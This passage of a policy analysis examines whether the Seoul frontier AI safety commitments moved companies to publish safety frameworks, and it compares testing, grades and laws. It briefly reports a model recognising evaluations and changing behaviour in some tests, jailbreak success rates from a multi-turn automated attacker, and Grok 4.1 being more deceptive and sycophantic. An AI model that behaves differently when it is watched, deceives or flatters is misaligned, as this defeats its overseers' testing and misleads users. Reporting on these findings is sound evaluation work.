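Meta's elicitation was much stronger than Amazon's. Meta tested a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, which had not been trained to refuse requests. It gave the model tools for the longer tasks and chose a prompt that brought out the model's general abilities. It did not fine-tune the model for misuse, because users would not have access to the weights. This makes sense for a model available only through Meta's own assistant, but it does not account for an attacker who steals the weights.

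Meta's own teams ran the assessment, and the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk made the main decisions about the model's risk level. The Future of Life Institute lists several outside contributors, including Irregular for cybersecurity and SecureBio for biosecurity. Another contributor, Apollo Research, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model it had tested before. A model that detects a test may not show its full capabilities. Meta checked 20 evaluations and found that this recognition affected the model's behaviour in three, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities.

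#### What Meta did about it

Meta's safeguards included training the model to refuse, detecting persistent attempts at misuse, and monitoring users' behaviour over time. In Meta's tests, the deployed assistant refused 98% of prompts about dangerous biology and 99.4% of prompts about chemical agents. Meta kept other details private to avoid helping attackers.

Refusing a direct request is easier than resisting a determined attacker. In a separate test of general harmful requests, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns got past Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Few of those requests may have been about weapons, and the test left out the assistant's extra protections, but the result is a reason not to treat 98% as the chance of stopping a skilled attacker.

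Meta had also given early versions of the model to a small share of its users before the full release. It ran preliminary assessments first and switched on the chemical and biological safeguards as a precaution.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, from June 2026, again could not rule out high chemical and biological risk from the new model before safeguards, and Meta relied on the same protections. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) also could not rule out high cyberattack risk before safeguards. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the Cybench challenges on a first attempt, up from 65.4% for Muse Spark, but succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts on a harder set of realistic attack scenarios.

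Outside developers can connect Muse Spark 1.1 to their own tools, so Meta added safeguards for that use. On the July version of the general test, the attacker's success rate was 0.5%, down from 25.2% for the model's predecessor.

None of these findings led Meta to withhold a model permanently. Its framework allows release once safeguards lower the risk, and Meta itself decides whether they have. But the threshold did lead Meta to say publicly that an unprotected version would be too risky to release, and to build protections.

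#### Meta was already testing

Meta had run tests of this kind before it had a framework. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's paper of July 2024, described an experiment in which pairs of participants had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with Llama 3.1 as well. The paper reported no significant uplift. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, Meta's model card for the first Llama 3 models had already mentioned an uplift test by outside experts.

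When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, two months after publishing its framework, the model card described chemical, biological and cyber evaluations in a few paragraphs and gave no scores. Meta's long, detailed reports began a year later, after SB 53 took effect. The framework's clearest contribution was to attach a risk level and a consequence to tests that Meta already knew how to run.

In one respect, Meta reported less in 2026 than in 2024. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of a human uplift trial for Muse Spark. The new benchmarks covered many more skills but did not measure how much better people would do with the model's help.

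### Grok 4 came out without a model card

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no model card and no published results from capability tests. Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, said publicly that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations. If so, outsiders who took the missing card as proof that xAI had not tested the model were wrong. They were right that they had no way to judge the tests.

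xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August, about six weeks after people began using the model, so readers could not use it to object before the release. Also in August, xAI dropped its draft cyber thresholds, which Stelling and colleagues noted Grok 4 had exceeded.

xAI did publish a card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025. The Future of Life Institute describes tests of biology, chemistry and hacking on a version without safeguards. That is better elicitation than Amazon documented for Nova Premier. But xAI assigned the model no risk level, named no outside testers and reported nothing on automated AI research. It also found that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and more sycophantic than its predecessor, without a threshold at which either would matter.

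### Before and after the frameworks

The table compares each company's models before and after February 2025, when Amazon and Meta published their frameworks and xAI published a draft. "Not established" means the company may or may not have reported tests.

| Company and model | Severe-risk results published? | Result against a threshold | Elicitation | Who tested or reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
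| **Before February 2025** | | | | |
| Amazon, Nova Pro (December 2024) | Scores in July 2025, as a baseline | No framework yet | Not stated | Amazon |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Yes, including a human uplift trial | No framework yet | Model with web search and other tools | Meta, with outside experts |
| xAI, Grok 2 (August 2024) | Not established | No framework yet | Not established | Not established |
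| **Since February 2025** | | | | |
| Amazon, Nova Premier (April 2025) | Yes, in July | Below all three | Filters on in some tests | Amazon, Nemesys, METR |
| Amazon, Nova 2 Lite (December 2025) | Summary in December, full report in January | Below all three | Several reasoning settings; use of filters unclear | Amazon, Nemesys, METR |
| Amazon, Nova 2 Pro (December 2025) | Summary without scores | Below all three | Not stated | Amazon, Nemesys, METR |
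| Amazon, Nova 2 Omni (December 2025) | Summary without scores | Below all three | Not stated | Mainly Amazon |
| Meta, Llama 4 (April 2025) | Yes, without scores | No catastrophic cyber risk found | Few details | Meta, with outside experts |
| Meta, Muse Spark (April 2026) | Yes, in detail | High for chemical and biological threats before safeguards | Refusal training left out, tools added | Meta and several outside groups |
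| Meta, Muse Spark Contemplating (June 2026) | Yes | High not ruled out for the same threats | Not established | Meta |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | Yes, in detail | High for the same threats, and not ruled out for cyber | Refusal training left out, tools added | Meta, with outside consultants |
| xAI, Grok 3 (February 2025) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
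| xAI, Grok 4 (July 2025) | Not at release; card in August | Exceeded cyber thresholds in the draft framework | Not established | xAI |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Yes, in a short card | No risk level assigned | Safeguards removed | No outside testers named |
| Microsoft, Nvidia, G42, Naver, Cohere and Magic, before and since | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

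Amazon shows the clearest change. Its Nova 2 document indicates that it already used outside red-teamers in 2024 and had partnerships for testing CBRN capabilities, so some of this work predated the framework. Under the framework, Amazon organised the work around three stated thresholds and brought in METR to review the AI research results. It later published verdicts on four models.

The last row leaves a large gap because it includes six of the nine late adopters with frameworks. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia could follow their frameworks fully and still have no result against a capability threshold to report, and Microsoft's screening rule could exempt its models. We could infer more from a missing report by G42, or by Magic if it deployed a frontier coding model.

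### How do signatories without a framework compare?

Mistral and Zhipu, two signatories that never published a framework, have reported much less testing than Amazon, Meta or xAI. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute looked for severe-risk tests of nine companies' flagship models and graded each company on how it assessed risks.

| Company | Signed at Seoul? | Published framework? | Model | Risk assessment grade |
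|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Before Seoul | GPT-5.5 | C+ |
| Anthropic | Yes | Before Seoul | Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Before Seoul | Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | After Seoul | Muse Spark | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | After Seoul | Grok 4.1 | D- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | No | GLM-5 | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Mistral Large 3 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | Qwen 3.5 Max | F |
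| DeepSeek | No | No | V4 | F |

Both late adopters with a framework got better grades than both signatories without one, whose grades were no better than those of two companies that never signed. This is consistent with frameworks leading to testing, but companies that take severe risks seriously might well both adopt a framework and run tests. The reviewers also relied mostly on public documents, which favours companies that publish a lot.

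Zhipu's case shows how easily a reader can assume that an unreported test was never run. The index records that the company released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety evaluations, but gives no details of them. Zhipu did report that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding real software flaws. Meta's Muse Spark scored 43.5% on the same benchmark. Meta used its score as evidence about the risk of cyberattacks, whereas Zhipu presented its own only as a measure of performance. Zhipu therefore had a relevant result, but not the threshold or analysis needed to make it a risk assessment. The company also told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety testing before release.

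The institute found no published tests of dangerous capabilities for Mistral Large 3, and no account of elicitation or outside testing. Mistral may have run tests privately, particularly since it signed the EU's Code of Practice, but its F is a fair grade for what it has made public.

The leaders' C+ is also a modest standard. The reviewers found that almost no company lets independent experts check its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI completed some outside testing only after a period of broad internal use. None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial for its flagship model in the index. Amazon, a late adopter that the index does not cover, had reported its trial of a low-cost model with nearly 800 participants about four months before the deadline for evidence. On this practice, it had gone further than any of the safety-adjacent labs had with the flagships under review.

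## What shows that the pledge itself moved companies?

Six of the late adopters' nine frameworks came out within nine days in February 2025, around the opening of the Paris summit. Five of those six companies linked their framework to the Seoul commitments. This is good evidence that the pledge affected when companies published. It is harder to show whether the pledge determined what they wrote, or whether they would have written anything without it.

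A pledge with no penalties could still produce a framework in several ways:

- A deadline gives a company's policy staff a date by which executives have to approve something.
- A public list of signatories lets journalists and campaigners see who has not delivered.
- The text of the commitments tells staff what the document should contain.
- The host governments are also regulators and customers, so companies may not want to disappoint them.
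- Outside experts can help a company that has never tested a model for severe risks.

Each of these should leave some trace in the public record, although deadlines and drafting help are much better documented than pressure from governments.

### The deadline

No late adopter published a first framework in the six months before February 2025. Then Meta published on 3 February and G42 (2025) on 6 February, and xAI (2025) dated its draft 10 February, the day the summit opened. Microsoft and Amazon also published in time for the opening, and Cohere announced its framework in a blog post on 11 February. Six of the nine frameworks therefore came out within nine days. At an even pace between the Seoul announcement and the end of 2025, the average for nine days would have been about one seventh of a framework.

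A week before the deadline, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted "several more of these in the next week" as companies tried to look as though they were meeting the commitments, and five more frameworks followed.

xAI offers a useful comparison between two deadlines. It met the governments' deadline with a draft and promised an updated version within three months. When xAI reissued the draft on 20 February, it repeated the promise. The final version came out on 20 August, three months late. With a summit approaching, xAI produced a document on the day, but it missed a date that it had set for itself and that had no public event attached.

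Companies had done less well at keeping an earlier promise to the UK government. At the Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. The Seoul deadline may have worked better partly because anyone can check whether a company has put a framework on its website, while outsiders can't easily see whether it has given a government access to a model.

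Some of the February documents also look hurried. Microsoft repeated most of a paragraph about security on the same page and wrote that safeguards should keep a model's risk at "lor medium". xAI's draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so the company could meet the deadline without changing anything it was doing at the time.

The deadline may only have changed when companies published frameworks they were going to publish anyway. Ben Garfinkel, the director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in the UK government's press release that he expected the commitments to "speed up" the creation of shared standards, which is a weaker claim than saying the commitments would create those standards. The deadline could also have delayed some frameworks. A company with a finished draft in October 2024 had a good reason to hold it until February, when publishing it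 would also count as keeping a promise.

METR found no new frameworks after March 2025. If companies had been adopting them at a steady pace for other reasons, some of those that missed the deadline should have published later that year. We would expect the lack of later frameworks if the deadline was the main cause, but also if every company willing to write one had simply aimed for the same date.

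### How companies explained their frameworks

Companies that mentioned the pledge described its role in quite different ways.

| Late adopter | Stated link to the Seoul commitments | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The framework "has its genesis in" them | Framework, 2025 and 2026 versions |
| Meta | "In line with" them | Framework and company newsroom |
| Amazon | "Consistent with" the company's endorsement of them | Framework |
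| G42 | "Reinforcing its commitment" to them and to the Bletchley Declaration | Press release |
| Cohere | Part of "several industry commitments", including Seoul | Blog post |
| xAI | None in the opening of the draft | |
| Nvidia | None in the introduction | |
| Naver | None in the 2024 framework or its launch announcement | |
| Magic | Published about seven months before signing | |

Only Microsoft described the pledge as the origin of its framework. It kept that description in its February 2026 version, although new laws had prompted the revision. Amazon's "consistent with" and Meta's "in line with" are weaker evidence, because a company could use either phrase about a framework it wrote for another reason. Meta (2025) was slightly more direct in its newsroom, where it said it was sharing the framework in line with "the commitment we made" at Seoul.

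Any of these companies might have cited the pledge only as a courtesy. Citing it is easy, and a company that had planned a framework anyway would still want credit for keeping its word. The five companies that cited Seoul also all published around the Paris summit, when the pledge was an obvious thing to mention, so the citations and the dates are not fully independent evidence.

Companies did not automatically credit the pledge. Naver (2024) did not mention the commitments in its framework, though it had more reason than most to do so, since it is a South Korean company and its founder, Lee Haejin, spoke at the Seoul summit. Naver's launch announcement presented the framework as the next step after its 2021 AI ethics principles and an ethics consultation process it set up in 2022.

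The dates suggest that Naver's account is at least partly right. According to Naver, Lee said on the day the governments announced the pledge that the company would publish its framework the following month. Naver published it on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks later (the August text discussed earlier came later). A large company would struggle to write such a document in that time, so the work had probably begun before the announcement. Naver must have known about the pledge before it became public, and preparing for the summit may have prompted or hastened the work. However, the February deadline cannot explain a framework that came out almost eight months early.

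Nvidia published its framework at about the time it signed the commitments. Signing may have led it to write the framework, or it may have signed because the framework was nearly ready.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives the pledge too much credit. It wrote that more than a dozen leading companies had published frameworks "after signing the Seoul Commitments". METR counted 12 companies that had published in total. Three of them published before the pledge existed and Magic published before signing it, which leaves eight that first published after signing.

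### What companies took from the text

Many of the pledge's ideas came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a company that adopted capability thresholds late could have copied them from either one without reading the pledge. Whether companies followed the pledge's more specific requests is a better test of its influence. In the UK government's text, companies are asked to give examples of intolerable risk, explain how they chose their thresholds, monitor how close a model is to crossing one, and describe the role of outsiders.

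Meta's framework matches these requests most closely. It covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", which is the pledge's exact definition. As examples, Meta lists six catastrophic outcomes, most with a scenario that could lead to them. In one scenario, a model carries out every step of a break-in to a fully patched corporate network, either quickly or for much less than the black-market price of the same service.

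Meta also explained how it chose those outcomes. Each had to meet four criteria:

- Someone can describe a plausible path to the outcome and simulate part of it.
- The harm would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
- Existing tools could not already produce the outcome at the same scale or cost, or in the same hands.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent it once the event had occurred.

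Meta monitors how close a model is to being dangerous by comparing it with similar models throughout development and watching for the abilities each scenario requires.

Microsoft met the same request by promising to run its general benchmarks at least every six months on the models its framework covers. These benchmarks have weaknesses as a screening rule, but they fit the pledge's wording about monitoring. Microsoft also said that its thresholds have no numbers because descriptions are more flexible while the science is young. It said internal and outside experts helped choose the dangers it tracks, but did not name any of them. Amazon's thresholds can serve as examples of intolerable risk, but Amazon said little about how it chose them.

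Most companies addressed only the part of Commitment VIII about involving outsiders in assessing risks. Amazon has specialist firms and academics attack its models, Meta holds workshops with outside experts "where relevant", and Microsoft involves them in evaluations "as appropriate". Naver described a public event held in April 2024, before the pledge, where participants tried to make language models produce harmful content in seven areas, including bias, disinformation and cyberattacks.

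Outside checks on whether a company keeps its own rules are much rarer. G42 promised annual external reviews of its compliance, whereas Microsoft relies on internal audit and its board. The pledge commits companies to explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so a company could satisfy that clause by stating that outsiders have no role.

Similar wording does not always show that the pledge influenced a company. Simkin and colleagues defined frontier AI for Nvidia in nearly the same terms as the governments did at Seoul, but they also cited a UK government paper from the 2023 Bletchley summit, so they may have drawn on earlier official documents. Cohere more clearly followed the pledge's deadline but not its content, since its framework deals mainly with business risks.

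### Recruitment and reminders

Very little is public about how officials persuaded companies to sign or reminded them to deliver. In their May 2024 press release, the UK and South Korea said they had "secured" the commitment. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, hoped companies would keep talking to governments and build networks with the AI Safety Institute. Neither government appears to have disclosed which companies it approached, which refused, or whether it contacted late companies before the Paris summit.

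The UK government added the last four signatories three days before the deadline. The technology ministry did not respond when MLex asked for comment, so it is not known whether officials recruited the four companies or the companies volunteered.

By then, the two leaders who had hosted the Seoul summit were no longer in charge. Rishi Sunak had lost the UK election in July 2024, and South Korea's parliament had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol in December. The pledge fell due at a summit hosted by France, which had not launched it. The February rush is therefore unlikely to have been an attempt to please the politicians who had asked for the pledge. Companies may still have wanted to keep their word to the British and South Korean states, or to avoid arriving in Paris with nothing to show.

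Company representatives' statements at the signing were a poor guide to what their companies would do. The press release quoted people from ten of the 13 original late adopters, and three of them (from G42, Inflection AI and Microsoft) mentioned companies' safety frameworks. Inflection's co-founder, Reid Hoffman, was the most specific and looked forward to "discussing our safety framework" at the French summit, but Inflection never published one. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, talked about the company's open-source models and did not mention a framework, yet Meta delivered one a week early.

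Inflection did not publish its framework, even though a co-founder had referred to it on a government website, with a date and a venue. This suggests that reputational pressure had a limited effect. However, Inflection had already lost most of its staff, so it probably had less reputation to protect than Meta or Amazon.

### Who helped companies write the frameworks?

Organisations close to AI safety research supplied much of the expertise. Amazon thanked METR for feedback on its draft. G42 said it had built its framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". According to G42's press release, their advice helped shape the sections on governance and reducing risk.

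METR also helped companies it did not advise directly. It published the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in August 2024, more than five months before the deadline, so late adopters could see what the existing frameworks contained. Its template for companies behind the frontier included ready-made thresholds, such as the ability to help someone without technical expertise develop, acquire or deploy a chemical or biological weapon.

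Another of METR's templates, an example "Safety and Security Framework" last updated in August 2025, came too late to influence the February frameworks (METR, 2025). It includes sample wording and blanks for a company to fill in, and METR released it into the public domain for anyone to copy. It draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, and xAI (2026) also used terms from that code in its June 2026 framework. Companies writing or revising a framework now may find European rules a more useful guide than the Seoul text.

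The Frontier Model Forum provided a common vocabulary. On the day of the Seoul announcement, its executive director, Chris Meserole, said that the Forum wanted to help "turn the commitments into practice". In 2024 it published a brief on what a safety framework should contain, and Nvidia later cited it. Amazon's framework refers readers to another Forum brief for an explanation of uplift studies and safeguard tests. Microsoft planned to share and adopt methods of reducing risk through the Forum, and Naver, which is not a member, said it would work with the Forum.

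Even Nvidia, whose introduction named no outside helper, relied on published safety research. Simkin and colleagues cited SaferAI's method for rating developers, a paper on risk thresholds and OpenAI's 2023 account of its approach to frontier risk. A company could therefore learn from the safety community without any personal contact.

The companies with closer contact wrote fuller frameworks. Forum members Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, together with G42, are the only late adopters with at least four of the five elements most closely tied to testing and acting on the results. This pattern is imperfect evidence that help improved the documents, because companies that take severe risks seriously are more likely to seek help, and because xAI has only two of the five elements even though a well-known safety researcher advised it.

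Still, it is fairly clear that the governments created the demand for a document by a certain date, while safety researchers and the Forum supplied much of the content. Companies pledged to set thresholds, but the pledge did not specify which abilities to test for, how to draw them out of a model, or what result should cause alarm. A company could get answers from METR, SaferAI or other developers, or it could write about risks it already understood, as Cohere did. The pledge was therefore more likely to spread capability testing to companies that also had contact with people who knew how to do it.

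Six signatories had published no framework even though help was available. On the web page where METR names them, it also offers to support companies that are considering a safety policy. They could also have adapted a public template with very little effort, so a shortage of expertise probably does not explain their failure to publish.

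## How much would have happened without the Seoul commitments?

Without the Seoul commitments, two to four of the late adopters' nine frameworks would probably still have been published by early 2025, and five to seven by the end of 2026. The second estimate is higher mainly because California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework. Both estimates are rough because governments and industry bodies had been asking the same companies for similar things since 2023, so any one framework could have several causes.

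### Earlier requests

On 21 July 2023, at the White House's request, Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft, along with the three safety-adjacent labs, promised to test their models for risks such as biological and cyber threats before release. Cohere, IBM and Nvidia made the same promise that September. So seven of the 17 late adopters had already promised some testing for severe risks eight to ten months before Seoul. But they had not promised to set thresholds or write a framework, and none had published a framework by May 2024. Five of the seven eventually published one, compared with four of the other ten late adopters. Even if the earlier promises made no difference, a lead at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

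The UK's request before the Bletchley summit was much closer to the Seoul commitments. In autumn 2023 the government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies under nine headings, one of which was responsible capability scaling. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft replied with statements of their practices, but METR counts none of these as a framework. Fifteen months later the same three companies published frameworks with thresholds. Unlike the earlier request, the Seoul commitments had the companies' signatures, listed what the document should contain, and set a deadline. But the request was not the only thing that had changed, because by then the companies also had more examples to copy and more capable models to worry about.

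The Frontier Model Forum is harder to rule out as a cause. Microsoft helped found it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before governments announced the Seoul commitments. The Forum points out that all its members now have a framework. Amazon and Meta joined so close to the Seoul announcement that the dates can't separate the effects of the two. But by then Microsoft had been a member for ten months without publishing a framework, which suggests that membership alone was not enough.

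California also came close to enacting SB 1047 in 2024, a bill that would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). While the bill was pending, the developers it covered had a good reason to start drafting safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, more than four months before the Paris summit. Any drafts begun for SB 1047 may have made the February frameworks easier to write, but the veto removed the legal reason to finish them.

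### What EU and California law require

The EU's AI Act was nearly finished when companies signed the Seoul commitments. The European Parliament had approved it in March 2024, and member states gave their final approval on 21 May, the day of the Seoul announcement. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates the start of duties for makers of general-purpose models to 2 August 2025 and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers to 2 August 2026. Models already on the market have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

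The Code of Practice explains in detail how a company can meet those duties. Independent experts released a first draft in November 2024 and the final text on 10 July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but any that don't must show in some other way that they meet the duties. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act generally presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

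The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has stricter rules on thresholds than the Seoul commitments. It requires every company to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier that its existing models have reached.

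METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests how to define a measurable tier. A model would reach the cyber tier if it had a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. For biology, METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it performs about as well on the relevant benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those models had already applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these particular tiers.

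Under the Code, companies must also run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations and complete a full risk assessment before release. They then send the EU's AI Office a report with all relevant results, an account of how testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They may release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. The Commission can fine a company that breaches the underlying duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

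Several of the duties are lighter for "similarly safe or safer" models. A new model qualifies if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a reference model already considered safe, and the company sees no other reason to expect greater risk. The company must also know the reference model in detail.

SB 53 has stronger publication requirements than the Code but much less detail on testing. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk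 of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework and, by the time it releases a new model, to publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played in them. If SB 53 had been in force in July 2025, xAI could not lawfully have released Grok 4 without publishing such a summary, assuming the model was above the law's computing threshold. The law doesn't name a test, define a dangerous level of ability or order anyone to halt, and as Moses points out, California has no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

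The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. For a company with annual revenue of $100 billion, that is 0.001% of revenue, while the AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

SB 53 excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore can't use this exclusion to dismiss a danger because a rival's model gives out the same information. The Seoul commitments left open whether developers could do this. Anthropic chose a baseline similar to SB 53's in 2023.

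| | Seoul commitments | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Framework due February 2025 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Thresholds | Companies choose the type | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | Companies describe how they define them |
| Tests | No specific duty | State-of-the-art evaluations | No specific test, but companies must follow their frameworks |
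| Halting | Promised if risk cannot stay below the threshold | Required if risk is not acceptable | Not required |
| Public framework | Yes | Summary, only if necessary | Yes |
| Public test results | Not explicitly required | Summary, only if necessary | Summary by release |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recounts. Illinois went further by requiring independent audits of large developers, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

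### What each cause predicts

Each of these causes should have affected different companies at different times.

| Possible cause | Who should have published | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Seven late adopters | From mid-2023 | None before Seoul, five afterwards |
| UK request of 2023 | Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, among others | Around November 2023 | Statements of practice, no new frameworks from these three |
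| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | After joining | All three in February 2025, but also six non-members |
| SB 1047 | Developers of the most powerful models | By September 2024 | Magic published in July 2024; large American developers did not |
| Seoul commitments | Signatories in any country | By 10 February 2025 | Six frameworks within nine days, but eight companies never published |
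| AI Act and Code | Companies with advanced models in Europe | By August 2025, perhaps privately | No new public frameworks from March to December 2025 |
| SB 53 | Large developers of the most advanced models | By January 2026 | Revised frameworks and fuller test reports |

Only the Seoul commitments would lead us to expect a cluster of frameworks in early February 2025. No law required a framework then, and the EU's duties were still six months away. Companies knew the Code was coming, since the first draft had been public for about three months. But a company writing its framework mainly to meet EU rules had a good reason to wait for the final text, because a framework published in February might have needed rewriting in July.

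The EU explanation fits Meta particularly poorly, since Meta published a framework in February and then refused to sign the Code. It also fits Naver and G42 poorly, because they do most of their business in Asia and the Middle East and had much less to fear from EU regulators. Neither company was in the Forum or had made a promise to the White House. G42's framework came out four days before the Paris deadline and is probably the clearest case of the pledge's influence. But G42 may also have wanted to appear responsible to Washington, because Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024 and it needed American approval for advanced chips.

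Preparing for EU law may have contributed to Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and xAI publishing frameworks. All four later signed at least the Code's safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). IBM and Mistral also signed it, but had not published a framework under the pledge. Four of the six late adopters that signed the safety chapter had therefore published a framework, compared with five of the 11 that did not sign. A gap at least this large would arise by chance more than one time in three, so we can infer very little about who published from who signed the Code.

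The laws seem to explain changes since the middle of 2025 better than the pledge does. The Future of Life Institute connected the fuller frameworks from Meta, xAI and the safety-adjacent labs to approaching American and European deadlines. Microsoft's 2026 revision and Meta's detailed reports on Muse Spark are also consistent with this explanation. The pledge may be why Meta had a framework in 2025, but it probably had much less effect on what Meta reported under it in 2026.

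#### Mistral

Mistral is based in the EU and signed both the pledge and the Code, but it had no public framework by June 2026. This suggests that these pressures do not reliably lead developers to publish one.

Mistral could break its Seoul promise and still comply with the Code. A company with a model covered by the safety chapter must give the AI Office its full framework within five business days of approving it, but must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. If all of its models qualify as similarly safe or safer, it doesn't have to publish even the summary.

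EU law could well have led more companies to write frameworks and run tests without the Seoul commitments, but outsiders might never have seen them. Public frameworks would have depended mostly on SB 53, which does not cover smaller companies or those whose models are trained with less computation. Its main duties probably do not apply to Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver.

### Companies that never signed

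DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, did not sign the pledge and have no published framework. All 12 companies on METR's December 2025 list of developers with published frameworks are signatories. This seems to suggest that signing made a difference, since otherwise we might expect at least one framework from a company that never signed.

However, companies did not sign at random. The governments could approach companies that already seemed willing, and a company planning a framework lost nothing by promising one. For example, the AI company Magic published its framework before signing, but anyone looking only at the final list would count it as a success for the pledge.

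DeepSeek and Alibaba also differ from most of the signatories that published frameworks. Chinese rules and customers shape what they do, and neither took part in the White House commitments or the Forum. The three Chinese signatories are a fairer comparison. None of them has published a framework either, so signing made no visible difference within China.

The Future of Life Institute also graded companies' safety frameworks. It gave Alibaba and DeepSeek a D- and an F, the same grades it gave Zhipu and Mistral, which signed the commitments but did not publish a framework.

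### An estimate for each company

The figures in this section are the author's illustrative judgements about nine companies, not measurements. A reader who disagrees with one can change it and add up the columns again.

For each company and date, the range gives a low and a high estimate of the chance that the company would have had a public framework by then. The estimates are for a world in which the UK and South Korea still held the Seoul summit but did not ask anyone for a framework, and the AI Act, the Code and SB 53 went ahead as they did. Nvidia's real framework may have come out a few weeks after February 2025, but the calculations count it as on time.

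| Company | By February 2025 | By end of 2026 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 70–95% | 75–95% | Published before signing; aims to automate AI research |
| Naver | 35–75% | 50–85% | Probably began before the announcement, but perhaps for the summit; new South Korean law |
| Nvidia | 10–40% | 30–70% | Drew on earlier research; says it isn't developing frontier models |
| Meta | 10–35% | 75–95% | Already ran tests and had joined the Forum; SB 53 |
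| Microsoft | 10–35% | 75–95% | Long ties to OpenAI and the Forum, but traces its framework to Seoul; three sets of laws |
| Amazon | 10–30% | 65–90% | Forum member with outside testers; probably SB 53 |
| xAI | 5–25% | 80–95% | Safety adviser, but only a draft on deadline day; SB 53 and the Code |
| G42 | 5–25% | 15–40% | Little exposure to either law; wants American chips |
| Cohere | 5–20% | 15–45% | Sceptical of severe risks; signed the Code, which may not require publication |
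| **Expected number** | **1.6–3.8** | **4.8–7.1** | |

Magic and Naver have high values because of their early dates. Microsoft's chance by February 2025 is low because the company had worked with OpenAI and the Forum for so long without publishing. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have the largest increases between the two dates. All four are large American developers that SB 53 covers or could easily cover.

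Comparing the two columns separates a framework that the pledge brought forward from one that it caused. Suppose Microsoft had a 20% chance of publishing by February 2025 without the pledge and an 85% chance by the end of 2026. Then there is a 20% chance that the pledge made no difference to whether Microsoft had a framework on either date. There is a 65% chance that it only brought the framework forward, and a 15% chance that Microsoft would still have had none at the end of 2026. Doing the same for all nine companies gives these totals:

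| Effect of the pledge | Using the low chances | Using the high chances |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, framework public by February 2025 anyway | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Brought forward from a date before the end of 2026 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Caused, no framework by the end of 2026 otherwise | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Total | 9.0 | 9.0 |

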